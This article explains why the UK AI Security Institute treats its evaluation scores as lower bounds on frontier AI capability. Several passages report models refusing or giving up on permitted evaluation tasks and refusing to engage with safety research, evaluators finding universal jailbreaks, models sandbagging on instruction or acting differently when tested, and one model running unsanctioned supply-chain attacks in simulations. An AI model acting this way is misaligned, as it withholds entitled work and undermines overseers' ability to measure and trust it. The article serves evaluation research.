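# Evaluation scores as lower bounds on AI capability in the reports of the UK AI Security Institute

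## What does it mean to call an evaluation score a lower bound?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Its results are usually scores, such as the share of tasks a model completed. In several reports, the institute has cautioned that these scores may understate what a model can do, and it has described some of them as lower bounds. A lower bound is a value that the true quantity equals or exceeds. If a score of 40% is a lower bound on a model's ability, the model might score higher with better tools or more computing time, but the score alone doesn't show how much higher. Anyone who uses the score to judge whether the model is dangerous needs to know exactly which quantity it bounds.

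The British government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out its founding remit, which is to evaluate advanced AI systems, research their safety, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. The institute advises government and does not license models. The government wrote that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it is not responsible for release decisions.

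Developers give AISI access to some models before release. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The kind of access affects what a test can find. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asked for versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. It also judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

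### How an agent evaluation runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To test whether it can carry out a task, evaluators connect it to software, called a scaffold, that turns the text into actions. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the procedure in their joint report on OpenAI's model o1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with text, and the scaffold extracts a command from it, runs the command in a closed virtual environment and adds the output to the next prompt. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or uses up its allowance. The tools for o1 included a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing commands and, for security tasks, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code.

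The allowance is often a token budget, which is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) an agent may use on one attempt before the evaluators stop it. Evaluators may also cap the number of turns, the time or the money spent. In the institute's recent work, the budget covers everything the model reads and writes. Because the scaffold sends the growing record of the attempt back to the model at each step, a long attempt can use tens of millions of tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the average attempt under a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10.

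A single long attempt also yields results for smaller token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the institute, records how many tokens an agent had used when it first reached its final score. An agent that finds the answer after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 20 million. Averaging over many attempts gives a capability curve, which shows how performance changes with the amount of compute an agent may use. A conventional score is one point on this curve.

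Because a model's output is partly random, evaluators repeat each task. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, while Pass@N is the fraction of tasks on which the agent succeeded in at least one of N attempts. Pass@N suits tasks where a user can easily check the result and so can keep trying until something works.

The o1 exercise illustrates the difference. The American staff ran the model ten times on each of 40 security challenges, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. US AISI and UK AISI reported an average success rate of 35% and a Pass@10 of 45%. So o1 solved 18 of the challenges at least once and failed all ten attempts on the other 22. If every attempt had had an independent 35% chance of success, Pass@10 would have been about 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or 99%. It was much lower because the successes were clustered, with o1 succeeding in nearly eight out of ten attempts on average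 on the 18 challenges it solved.

### The institute's cyber tests

Much of the institute's published evidence about budgets comes from cybersecurity, where it uses a suite of short, separate challenges and two long simulated attacks.

The narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. In this format, known in security as "capture the flag", the designers hide a piece of text, the flag, in the target, and the agent proves its success by retrieving it. Each task tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering, cryptography or the exploitation of websites. The institute grades difficulty in four levels, from "technical non-expert" through "apprentice" and "practitioner" to "expert". The number of tasks varies a little between publications. McFadyen and colleagues used 71, and AISI's *More compute, more capability*,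 from July 2026, plots 78.

Evaluators also use the suite to estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluators fit a curve of the model's success against the estimated time an expert would take on each task, then find where the curve crosses the chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a rate of 80% and gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. This means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, in the institute's setup, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. A horizon depends on the token budget, just as a success rate does. It also depends on human timings that are partly guesses, because the institute timed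 experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain together many steps of an attack. The institute's ranges represent small, undefended company networks to which the attacker has already gained access. In one range, "The Last Ones", the agent must explore the network, steal credentials and move from machine to machine, and finally steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

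A cyber range can produce more than one score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its score is 30% if we count completed attacks, but 69% if we count steps, because it completed an average of 22 of the 32. Both scores are correct, but a lower bound on one measure is not a lower bound on the other.

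### The ceiling and the lower bound

The scaffold and the budget are part of elicitation, the work that evaluators or users do after training to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and setups where copies of the model criticise one another. The institute's October 2024 account adds fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) and circumventing safeguards.

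Now fix a model, a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Let *s(e, b)* be the model's true success rate under elicitation method *e* and budget *b*, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if the evaluators could repeat the test without end. (A measured rate only estimates this, with some sampling error.) Let *R* be a stated range of methods and budgets, that is, a list of the pairs *(e, b)* under consideration. The ceiling over that range is the best of the success rates in it:

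*C(R)* = the maximum of *s(e, b)* over all pairs *(e, b)* in *R*.

A maximum is at least as large as every value it is taken over, so for any pair in *R*,

*s(e, b)* ≤ *C(R)*.

Calling a score a lower bound means only that this inequality holds. It holds even if the evaluators are unskilled and the scaffold is badly designed. Even a score of 0% is a lower bound, though not a useful one.

The ceiling is undefined until someone states *R*. An amateur might type questions into a chat window, while a state agency can fine-tune the model, write its own scaffolds and pay for hundreds of millions of tokens. Even if both start with the same model, the amateur's ceiling is the best result available from a few ordinary prompts, and the agency's is the best result from anything its engineers can build. Adding methods or budgets to a range can raise the ceiling but never lower it. AISI makes the related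 point that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. McFadyen and colleagues connect the high-budget end of a capability curve with well-resourced actors and the low end with misuse by people who have less to spend.

A score is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling of a range of setups only if the range includes the setup that produced the score. A result from an agent with 50 million tokens and no safeguards is a lower bound on what the state agency could get. It may be higher than anything the amateur could get, because the amateur cannot reproduce the setup. The scoring rule also has to match. A Pass@10 score can exceed the ceiling for single attempts, unless the range counts ten tries as one method with ten times the budget.

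### Why a success proves more than a failure

One genuine success under any pair *(e, b)* in *R* is enough to show that a model can do a particular task somewhere in *R*. Showing that it cannot would require it to fail under every pair, and a realistic range includes prompts nobody has tried and scaffolds nobody has written. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task in that setup. Even a few failures in the same setup leave some doubt about whether the model can do the task there, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

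For example, AISI reports that none of the models it tested completed the cyber range The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded only incomplete attacks, even for models that can finish the range with a larger budget.

Failures are also harder to interpret. When Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, AISI warned against concluding that it was poor at attacking industrial systems. The model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the test produced little evidence about that ability. The following month, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later version of the model, had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not show whether the April version could have succeeded with better elicitation, because the two versions do not count as the same model under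 the definition.

### A worked example

Take a model and 100 tasks, and suppose that three setups have the following true success rates. Setup A, a plain scaffold with a small budget, gives 20%. Setup B keeps the scaffold and enlarges the budget, and gives 35%. Setup C adds a better scaffold to the larger budget and gives 50%. The ceiling depends on which setups a user has:

| Setups in the range | Ceiling | Distance of A's score from the ceiling | Is C's 50% a lower bound on this ceiling? |
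|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | none | No |
| A and B | 35% | 15 points | No |
| A, B and C | 50% | 30 points | Yes, and equal to it |
| A, B, C and an untested setup D | 50% or more | 30 points or more | Yes |

All three scores are valid lower bounds in the last two rows, but once an evaluator knows that C reaches 50%, the 20% from A adds nothing to the estimate of the model's maximum capability. Averaging the three to 35% would be a mistake, because a capable user will choose the best setup.

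The scores also don't determine what D would achieve. Nothing in the definition implies that the steps from 20% to 35% to 50% will continue to 65%. D might do worse than A, in which case the ceiling stays at 50%.

A combination of setups can also score higher than any of the three alone, which the average doesn't show. In a simplified case, each setup either always or never solves a given task, and A solves five tasks on which C fails. A user who runs both C and A on every task, and can recognise a correct answer, will solve at least 55 of the 100. Running both is itself a method, and its budget is the sum of the two, so a range that allows it has a ceiling of at least 55%, although no single setup scored above 50%.

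An evaluator with time for only one setup might run A and publish 20%. Without an estimate or upper limit for the distance between that score and the ceiling, 20% is an unquantified lower bound. It would be correct whether the ceiling over the full range were 22% or 95%.

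## What has the institute said about its own scores?

AISI has made three kinds of cautionary statement about its own scores, which differ in how much they assert. As before, *s* is a published score and *C(R)* is the ceiling over a range of setups. Saying that a score may understate capability leaves open whether *s* < *C(R)*. Saying that it does understate capability asserts that *s* < *C(R)*, so some other setup in the range would do better. Calling a score a lower bound asserts only that *s* ≤ *C(R)*. When AISI used the term "lower bound", it attached a condition.

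AISI (2024) published its first technical post in May 2024, with results from five language models in public use, and called it a snapshot. AISI and its American counterpart published two joint reports that winter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Four posts from March to July 2026 covered cyber tests and their budgets.

| Date | Source and subject | Wording | Kind of statement |
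|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Results "may understate the level of capability" | Possibility |
| December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, o1 | Results "may understate the level of capability" | Possibility |
| December 2025 | AISI, trends across models | "we may generally underestimate the ceiling of capabilities" | Possibility |
| March 2026 | AISI, larger budgets in cyber tests | Standard setups "may now be underestimating the ceiling" | Possibility |
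| April 2026 | AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | The model is "at least capable of" certain attacks | Minimum capability |
| May 2026 | AISI, cyber time horizons | The setup "understates what frontier models can do" | Assertion |
| July 2026 | AISI, compute during tests | On a rising curve, "the reported score is a lower bound" | Conditional assertion |

### The joint reports of 2024

The two joint reports based their caveat on cost. US AISI and UK AISI had spent much less on running each model than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. A user could spend the difference on longer attempts, more attempts or a better agent, and the model might then do better. The range *R* behind this caveat covers what a user could do with the model for about the price of human labour, and excludes what a government could do by spending far more.

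Both reports also contain a firmer forecast, that users "will likely discover additional techniques" for improving the model's performance. Staff had only limited time with each model before its release. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they also expected users to get past its safeguards more thoroughly. They wrote that longer testing, more resources, more agent designs and monitoring after release would support clearer conclusions.

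The British staff had further reasons to think that their cyber scores were too low. During the Claude tests, they found faults in the agent's Python tool and in how it handled one of its settings. Fixing these raised the scores, which suggested to them that further gains might be possible. They had also tried only one type of agent and had not adapted it to particular tasks.

The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received made errors when it called tools and formatted its output, so staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover. In the cyber section of the o1 report, UK AISI wrote that it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1", because of the time available and the limitations of the exercise. The two institutes also noted that UK AISI's suite had only two tasks at expert level and none at the level of a state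 attacker. Even a perfect score would not have measured the upper end of o1's ability.

The o1 cyber scores therefore fit the description of an unquantified lower bound, although neither joint report applies the term "lower bound" to a model's capability. The closest phrase is in an appendix to the Claude report, where the American staff described a set of message counts as "lower bounded at 20" because the agent could not submit its work in fewer than 20 messages.

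The o1 report includes a warning about error bars that is missing from the Claude report. The bars are based on how much results vary from task to task, and US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they do not show how far results might change with a different agent design. On the American set of 40 security challenges, o1's Pass@10 was 45%, plus or minus 8 percentage points. With a better agent, o1 could score well above the resulting range of 37% to 53% without contradicting the published figure.

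### The disclaimer about safety

Both joint reports begin with nearly the same disclaimer. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether any system "is safe or appropriate for release". They explained that the tests covered a specific set of domains, the findings were preliminary, and the methods were still changing quickly. They added that assessing the size and probability of a risk would require information that the tests did not provide.

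The disclaimer is separate from the caveat that scores may understate capability. Even if the staff had found o1's exact ceiling on every task, they would not have known who would use the model, how well its safeguards would work after release or how strong the defences of real targets were. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. The disclaimer applies to high scores as well as low ones, since neither establishes whether a model is safe to release.

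AISI did not repeat this disclaimer in the four posts from 2026, but there is no sign in them of a change in position. The institute's founding remit had already ruled out designating any system as safe.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report applies the lower-bound caveat to all its results in a single sentence of the introduction. An appendix repeats the caveat, adds that it applies "particularly in adversarial scenarios", and gives three reasons for it. AISI often had no access to the interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model, did not maximise the compute that models could use during a test, and did not always experiment with purpose-built scaffolds.

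Here AISI listed kinds of elicitation that it had left out, whereas in the joint reports it had compared its spending with the cost of human labour. It depends on developers for access to fine-tuning, but compute and scaffolding were largely its own choice.

AISI's wording is hard to apply to any particular result. AISI combined its results without naming the models, and wrote that it "often" lacked one kind of access and did "not always" carry out one kind of experiment. A reader of the charts can't tell which models had a purpose-built scaffold, and therefore which scores are likely to be furthest below what the model can do.

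In the same appendix, AISI also warned that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real use, where delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems all matter. A score can therefore overstate what a model would achieve in practice, even if it is below the best the model could do on the test.

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. Because a shorter doubling time means faster progress, this is a lower bound on the speed of progress. The executive summary gives the eight-month figure without saying that it is an upper bound.

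The charts could also understate the pace of progress. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later, updated version but plotted the score at the original release date. If the update had improved the model, the older point is too high and the rise to the newer models looks too gradual.

### Firmer wording in March and April 2026

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, explained why the problem had become more serious. AISI wrote that until recently larger budgets had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, and so plateaued early. This seemed to have changed in cyber tests since November 2025, as newer models made productive use of much larger budgets. AISI therefore wrote that standard setups may "now" be underestimating the ceiling. A small budget that gave a reasonable estimate for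 an older model could give a poor one for a newer model on the same test.

In the March post, AISI also wrote, without a "may", that "evaluations run at insufficient budgets will underestimate the true horizon of the model". This is almost true by definition, because a budget is insufficient if a larger one would raise the success rate, and evaluators calculate the time horizon from success rates. It is harder to find out which budgets are insufficient. AISI recommended that evaluators plot success against budget to see whether more compute would still make a significant difference.

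AISI also recommended that evaluators state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. It wrote that policymakers and developers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets". It limited the underlying finding to cyber tasks. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons, suggested that the same pattern might not hold for all software engineering.

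The Mythos Preview report followed in April. After Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network, AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks without human help, once someone had gained access to them. This lower bound describes the kind of network the model can attack instead of giving a percentage. It is based on a successful attack, so it does not depend on any argument about what a larger budget might have achieved.

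AISI also described the limits of this lower bound. It could not say whether the model would be able to attack a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget.

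### Why AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens

AISI made its firmest statement about its scores in May 2026, in the post on how quickly cyber time horizons were growing. It deliberately tested the models in a way that understated their capability, giving each one a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, which it described as a relatively low limit. It knew from its own tests on the cyber ranges that models could use far more tokens.

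Its main reason was to keep results comparable over time. If evaluators had tested a 2024 model with 2.5 million tokens and a 2026 model with 50 million, any increase in the time horizon would have reflected both the improvement in the models and the larger budget. When every model has the same budget, the budget cannot explain a difference in their time horizons.

Even with the same token cap, some models may fall further short of their best performance than others. AISI noted that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so the cap probably understates a 2026 model's capability more than a 2024 model's. The series shows how models compare on a small budget, but it is a poor guide to how they compare at their best. In later work, AISI found that the trend is steeper on a larger budget.

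The other reason was that AISI could not calculate time horizons without the cap. To find an 80% horizon, evaluators need tasks on which the model fails fairly often, and the low budget produces those failures. AISI reported that when it removes the cap, the model succeeds on nearly everything, including the longest tasks, so the fitted curve does not fall to 80% anywhere in the range of the data.

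By May 2026, two models were reliably solving all or nearly all of the suite's longest tasks, even with the cap on their budget. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI therefore gave both models' horizon estimates very wide error bars at the upper end. A larger budget alone would not give a better estimate for models this strong, because the suite has too few long, difficult tasks.

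This post is in some tension with the one from March, in which AISI had asked for estimates of the ceiling instead of figures at a fixed budget. The two are compatible if they serve different purposes. The capped series tracks the rate of improvement under constant conditions, and AISI presented it as a way to follow a trend. A single figure from it, such as the 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is misleading if taken as the longest task the model can manage.

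AISI does not apply the cap of 2.5 million tokens to all its tests. In its April 2026 results, the cap applied to the two easier levels of the narrow cyber suite, where the chart goes back to models from November 2022. The limit was 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks, where the chart begins in August 2025. This is consistent with AISI's stated reason, since the low limit remains where there is a long series to continue.

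### "Lower bound" with a condition attached

Around the start of July 2026, AISI described a score as a lower bound if the capability curve is still rising when the evaluation stops. It contrasted such a score with "the ceiling of the model's capability", so it evidently meant a score below the ceiling. This is narrower than the definition *s* ≤ *C(R)*, under which a score on a plateau is also a lower bound and may equal the ceiling.

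AISI's condition is more useful in practice than "may understate", which evaluators can say of any result without looking at the data. To meet the condition, they have to test at several budgets and look at the curve, and anyone who sees the curve can check the claim. The condition also excludes some results, such as those on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks. Every model's score there plateaued within its usual budget, so AISI had no grounds for saying that more compute would have raised it.

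Still, the condition is not a reliable test in either direction. A curve that rises up to the last token might level off immediately afterwards, although this would be a coincidence if it had been rising steadily. A flat curve is more misleading. For The Last Ones, a curve of completed attacks would be flat at zero below 30 million tokens, which would make more compute look useless. Counting the individual steps of the attack would have been a better guide, because models were still making progress through the range.

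The condition also concerns only compute. A curve for one scaffold can be flat even if a better scaffold or fine-tuning would raise the whole curve. The condition therefore cannot detect two of the three reasons in the Trends Report, the lack of fine-tuning and the lack of purpose-built scaffolds.

In the same post, AISI summarised its earlier statements with more or less confidence than it had first expressed. It described the March results as suggesting that modest limits on compute "understate" capability, though it had originally written that standard setups "may" underestimate it. It also softened the May statement from "understates" to "could understate". This looks more like loose phrasing than a retraction prompted by new evidence, because the July results showed horizons rising severalfold when AISI raised the cap.

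AISI also said it now tests frontier models at several compute budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how results vary with the budget. It is trying to define what it calls "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

### A practice that varies by document

The institute's caveats about its scores vary in strength from one document to the next, and sometimes within a document. The reasons it gives also vary, and include low spending, short access, missing fine-tuning and a deliberate cap. It used "understates" without qualification in May 2026 but made a conditional statement in July, so its claims have not grown steadily stronger over time. AISI came closest to a general rule in the July post, where it wrote that evaluations should report capability curves, especially when performance may still be rising.

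None of the statements in the table gives a figure for how far the ceiling is above the score. Larger budgets raised some scores by a known amount, but the ceiling may be higher still.

AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second Trends Report. On 28 September, AISI reported that a new evaluation had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services that they rely on.) This kind of result measures how often a model does something without permission, whereas a capability score measures how well it performs a task that the evaluators set. The rate of such behaviour could be higher or lower in other circumstances, so the rate in one set of simulations isn't necessarily a lower bound.

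## Why can an agent evaluation understate what a model can do?

An agent can fail at a task its model can do for reasons other than a small token budget. The scaffold may be too simple, or the evaluators may have been unable to fine-tune the model and had too little time to learn how it behaves. A software fault can block a correct command. The model may refuse the task, and in principle it could underperform on purpose. Any of these can leave a score *s* below the ceiling *C(R)* if the range *R* includes a setup without the problem.

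### Simple scaffolds

A plain scaffold only passes commands and results back and forth, so a model that loses track of its plan gets no help. US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 with a plain scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. UK AISI tried no other scaffold for the cyber tasks, though it noted that some existing ones might have improved the model's performance.

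In the Trends Report, AISI measured how much a better scaffold can raise scores on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks. It compared the strongest model in a minimal ReAct scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built by the same date. The better scaffolds reliably produced higher scores. The gap was largest in late 2024, when AISI put the benefit at "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

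AISI's wording could mean an increase of almost 40 percentage points or a relative increase of almost 40%. If the minimal scaffold had scored 30%, the better one would have scored nearly 70% on the first reading but only about 42% on the second. Given this ambiguity, it is safer to treat the figure as evidence of a large gap than as a measure of its exact size.

The gap was also large enough to distort comparisons between generations of models. AISI found that, historically, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who used only the minimal scaffold would therefore have given the new model a lower score than an older model had already achieved with a better scaffold.

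By the time of the December 2025 report, the two lines showed signs of converging. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less, whether the strongest agents were running out of tasks to improve on, or whether developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust results from minimal scaffolds. The earlier gap may also overstate how much scaffolds help with other work, because outside developers could tune theirs for a well-known public benchmark.

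In a smaller experiment on its own cyber tasks, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model. They changed its command-line tool and standing instructions, and altered its design to handle long tasks better. AISI reported that the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points under the same 2.5-million-token limit. The new scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as a non-optimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

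It isn't clear how far this gain would extend to new tasks. In the main text, AISI described it as an improvement on the development set, the tasks staff use for tuning, but in the chart caption it wrote that staff had tuned on a separate set. If staff measured the gain on the tasks they had tuned for, some of it may come from adjustments that help only on those tasks.

### No fine-tuning and little time

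Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a scaffold changes only the software around it. Fine-tuning can make a model reliably do something that it does only occasionally when prompted. AISI often can't fine-tune a model, so it can't measure how much difference this would make.

AISI has more freedom with open models, which anyone can download and modify. In its research on political persuasion, AISI found that small open models with extra training for persuasion could rival larger and more expensive ones, and that this training raised persuasiveness more than increasing model size did. The research tested models in conversations with people, not as agents, and the training may have taught them something new instead of bringing out an existing ability. Even so, a test of the original small models would have been a poor guide to how persuasive they could become with more training.

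If a developer doesn't let customers fine-tune a closed model, testing it without fine-tuning can understate only what the developer's own staff, or someone who has stolen the model, could get it to do.

Short access before release can also lower scores, though less directly, because evaluators need time to read failed attempts, work out what went wrong and try something else. The cyber experiment shows how much two weeks of this work can raise scores on a model AISI could already run. In a pre-release test, staff have to fit this work, the tests themselves and the report into the access period.

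US AISI and UK AISI warned that a scaffold may suit some models better than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. For the software engineering tests in the o1 exercise, UK AISI ran the development tasks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and fixed errors serious enough to stop tasks from working, but did not otherwise adjust the agent to improve performance. In these tests, o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67%. Some of this difference could come from an agent that suited Claude better rather than from a difference in ability, but the results don't show how much.

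### Tool-calling faults in o1

A scaffold has to extract a command from the model's text before running it. If the command is in the wrong format, the scaffold may reject it or run something else. An automatic marking system then records the same failure whether the model chose the right action but formatted it wrongly or couldn't find the right action at all.

The early version of o1 had faults of this kind, and US AISI and UK AISI described how they dealt with them. Staff first ran the tests on a development set and read the results by hand to find problems that might have held the model back. They then changed the prompts and test environments and ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so staff returned to the development tasks to make the faults less frequent, then ran the full set again and reported the results.

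The staff claimed only to have made the faults less frequent. They wrote that a version of o1 "better optimized for tool use" might do better on many of the tests, and made no claims about other versions of the model. UK AISI also acknowledged that its marking could fail good work over a small formatting error. Staff did not read every attempt at the software tasks, so they may have missed some of these cases.

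The o1 model's trouble with tool calls may have lowered its score on Bugged Tools, a group of tasks in which the agent has to get answers from external tools and notice when a tool is faulty. It succeeded in 24% of attempts, while o1-preview, an earlier model from the same developer, succeeded in 73%. With ten attempts per task, the figures were 64% and 97%. US AISI and UK AISI did not connect this gap to the trouble with tool calls. o1 may instead have been worse at these tasks, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

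Faults can also arise in the computers that run the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US. It warns that a provider may run a model in a degraded state, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory or by limiting how much text it can read. Such changes are hard to see in an average score. The network advises evaluators to compare a small early sample with published results and investigate any large difference.

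### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

A transcript is the full log of an attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages, its commands and the output of its tools. In October 2025, UK AISI published a study of transcripts from its cyber tests, to see whether faults had affected the scores. It had run nine models ten times on each of 71 tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers and were publicly released between February 2024 and May 2025. Instead of naming them, AISI labelled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest for each developer.

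Every model used a ReAct agent with five tools. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The results appeared to show steady progress. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

Staff began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used software to measure the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and checked some of them with keyword searches and with another language model. They found these faults:

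| Fault | Models | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A standard phrase refusing to help | B4 | 30% of transcripts |
| The same phrase | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| A warning about the developer's usage policy | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| Calling the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do | B1, B2 and B3 | 20–60% of messages, on ten unsolved tasks |
| Messages without a tool call | B1, B2 and B3 | More than 25% of messages |
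| Little use of reasoning mode, although staff had set it to "high" | A3 and A4 | No single figure |

B4 was the worst case. In about 30% of its attempts, it did not engage with the task at all, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were some form of refusal. It usually entered the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which rejected it as a wrong answer, and the loop continued. B4 used this tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, an average of roughly 85 times per attempt.

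Models B1, B2 and B3 more often gave up partway through, which UK AISI called a soft refusal. The model would make a first attempt, then summarise its progress or ask for help, though no one was there to give it. When a message contained no command, the scaffold sent a standard instruction to continue. These exchanges used up tokens and filled the context window, which may have made the model's later work worse.

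The effect of refusals on a score depends on how they are distributed across tasks. The study's main measure was Pass@10. If B4 had refused at random in 30% of attempts, it would still have made about seven real attempts at a typical task, and its Pass@10 would have fallen only slightly. If it had refused all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, its score could have been up to 30 percentage points too low. AISI wrote that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks the model had not attempted, which suggests that the refusals were concentrated in certain tasks.

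AISI did not repair the faults and rerun the tests, so it could not say how many more tasks the models would have solved, only that B4 "may have achieved a much higher pass rate". Its checks of the language model's labels were also fairly rough, since staff looked at examples but did not measure how often the labels were wrong.

The study offers some evidence that newer models have fewer of these problems. On the tasks that AISI checked with a language model, A4 and B5 almost never refused or gave up. But the keyword search found policy warnings in nearly a third of B5's transcripts. The keyword search counted every transcript with at least one warning, while the other check measured the share of messages in which the model refused or gave up, so that share can be low even when a safeguard has intervened in many attempts.

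UK AISI recommended that evaluators look for faults in their own results using more than one method, and publish the outcome of these checks with the scores. In 2026, AISI published a guide to analysing transcripts with its tool Inspect Scout and released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work.

### Refusals and real inability

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many of the institute's tests involve those requests. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Someone who gets past the safeguard may get a much better result.

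In the Trends Report, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later.

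If refusals lower a model's score, the score may be close to the most that someone without a jailbreak could get from the model, but far below what an expert could get with a day to look for one.

Refusals have remained a problem in the institute's more recent tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research. This was a test of behaviour rather than capability, but refusals limit both kinds of test because evaluators learn little about how a model would have done the work it declined.

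The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that no robust method exists to avoid unintended refusals. It advises evaluators to check the logs for them, and to record whether the model's safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to bypass those safeguards.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model strategically does worse on a test than it could. Unlike the other causes, it could mislead even evaluators who read the transcripts, because the model's failures might look like honest mistakes. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but in December 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously. It checked more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found none in which a model reasoned about an intention to underperform, although it accepted that its monitoring might have missed some cases.

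Its staff found a few cases in which models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. This could affect a score even if the model wasn't trying to hide an ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such remark doesn't rule out that the model noticed.

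In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also from December 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that further training reliably restored the performance of sandbagging models, but better prompts did not. AISI had listed no later post on sandbagging as of 26 October 2026, so its published position is still that models can sandbag, but that it has not seen them do so unprompted.

### The elicitation protocol of 2025

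In July 2025, AISI described a protocol that it had written to make its elicitation experiments more consistent. Until then, methods had varied between teams, and it was hard to apply what staff had learned from one model to the next. The protocol is a checklist, and AISI grouped its items by purpose. In roughly the order in which an evaluator would use them, they are:

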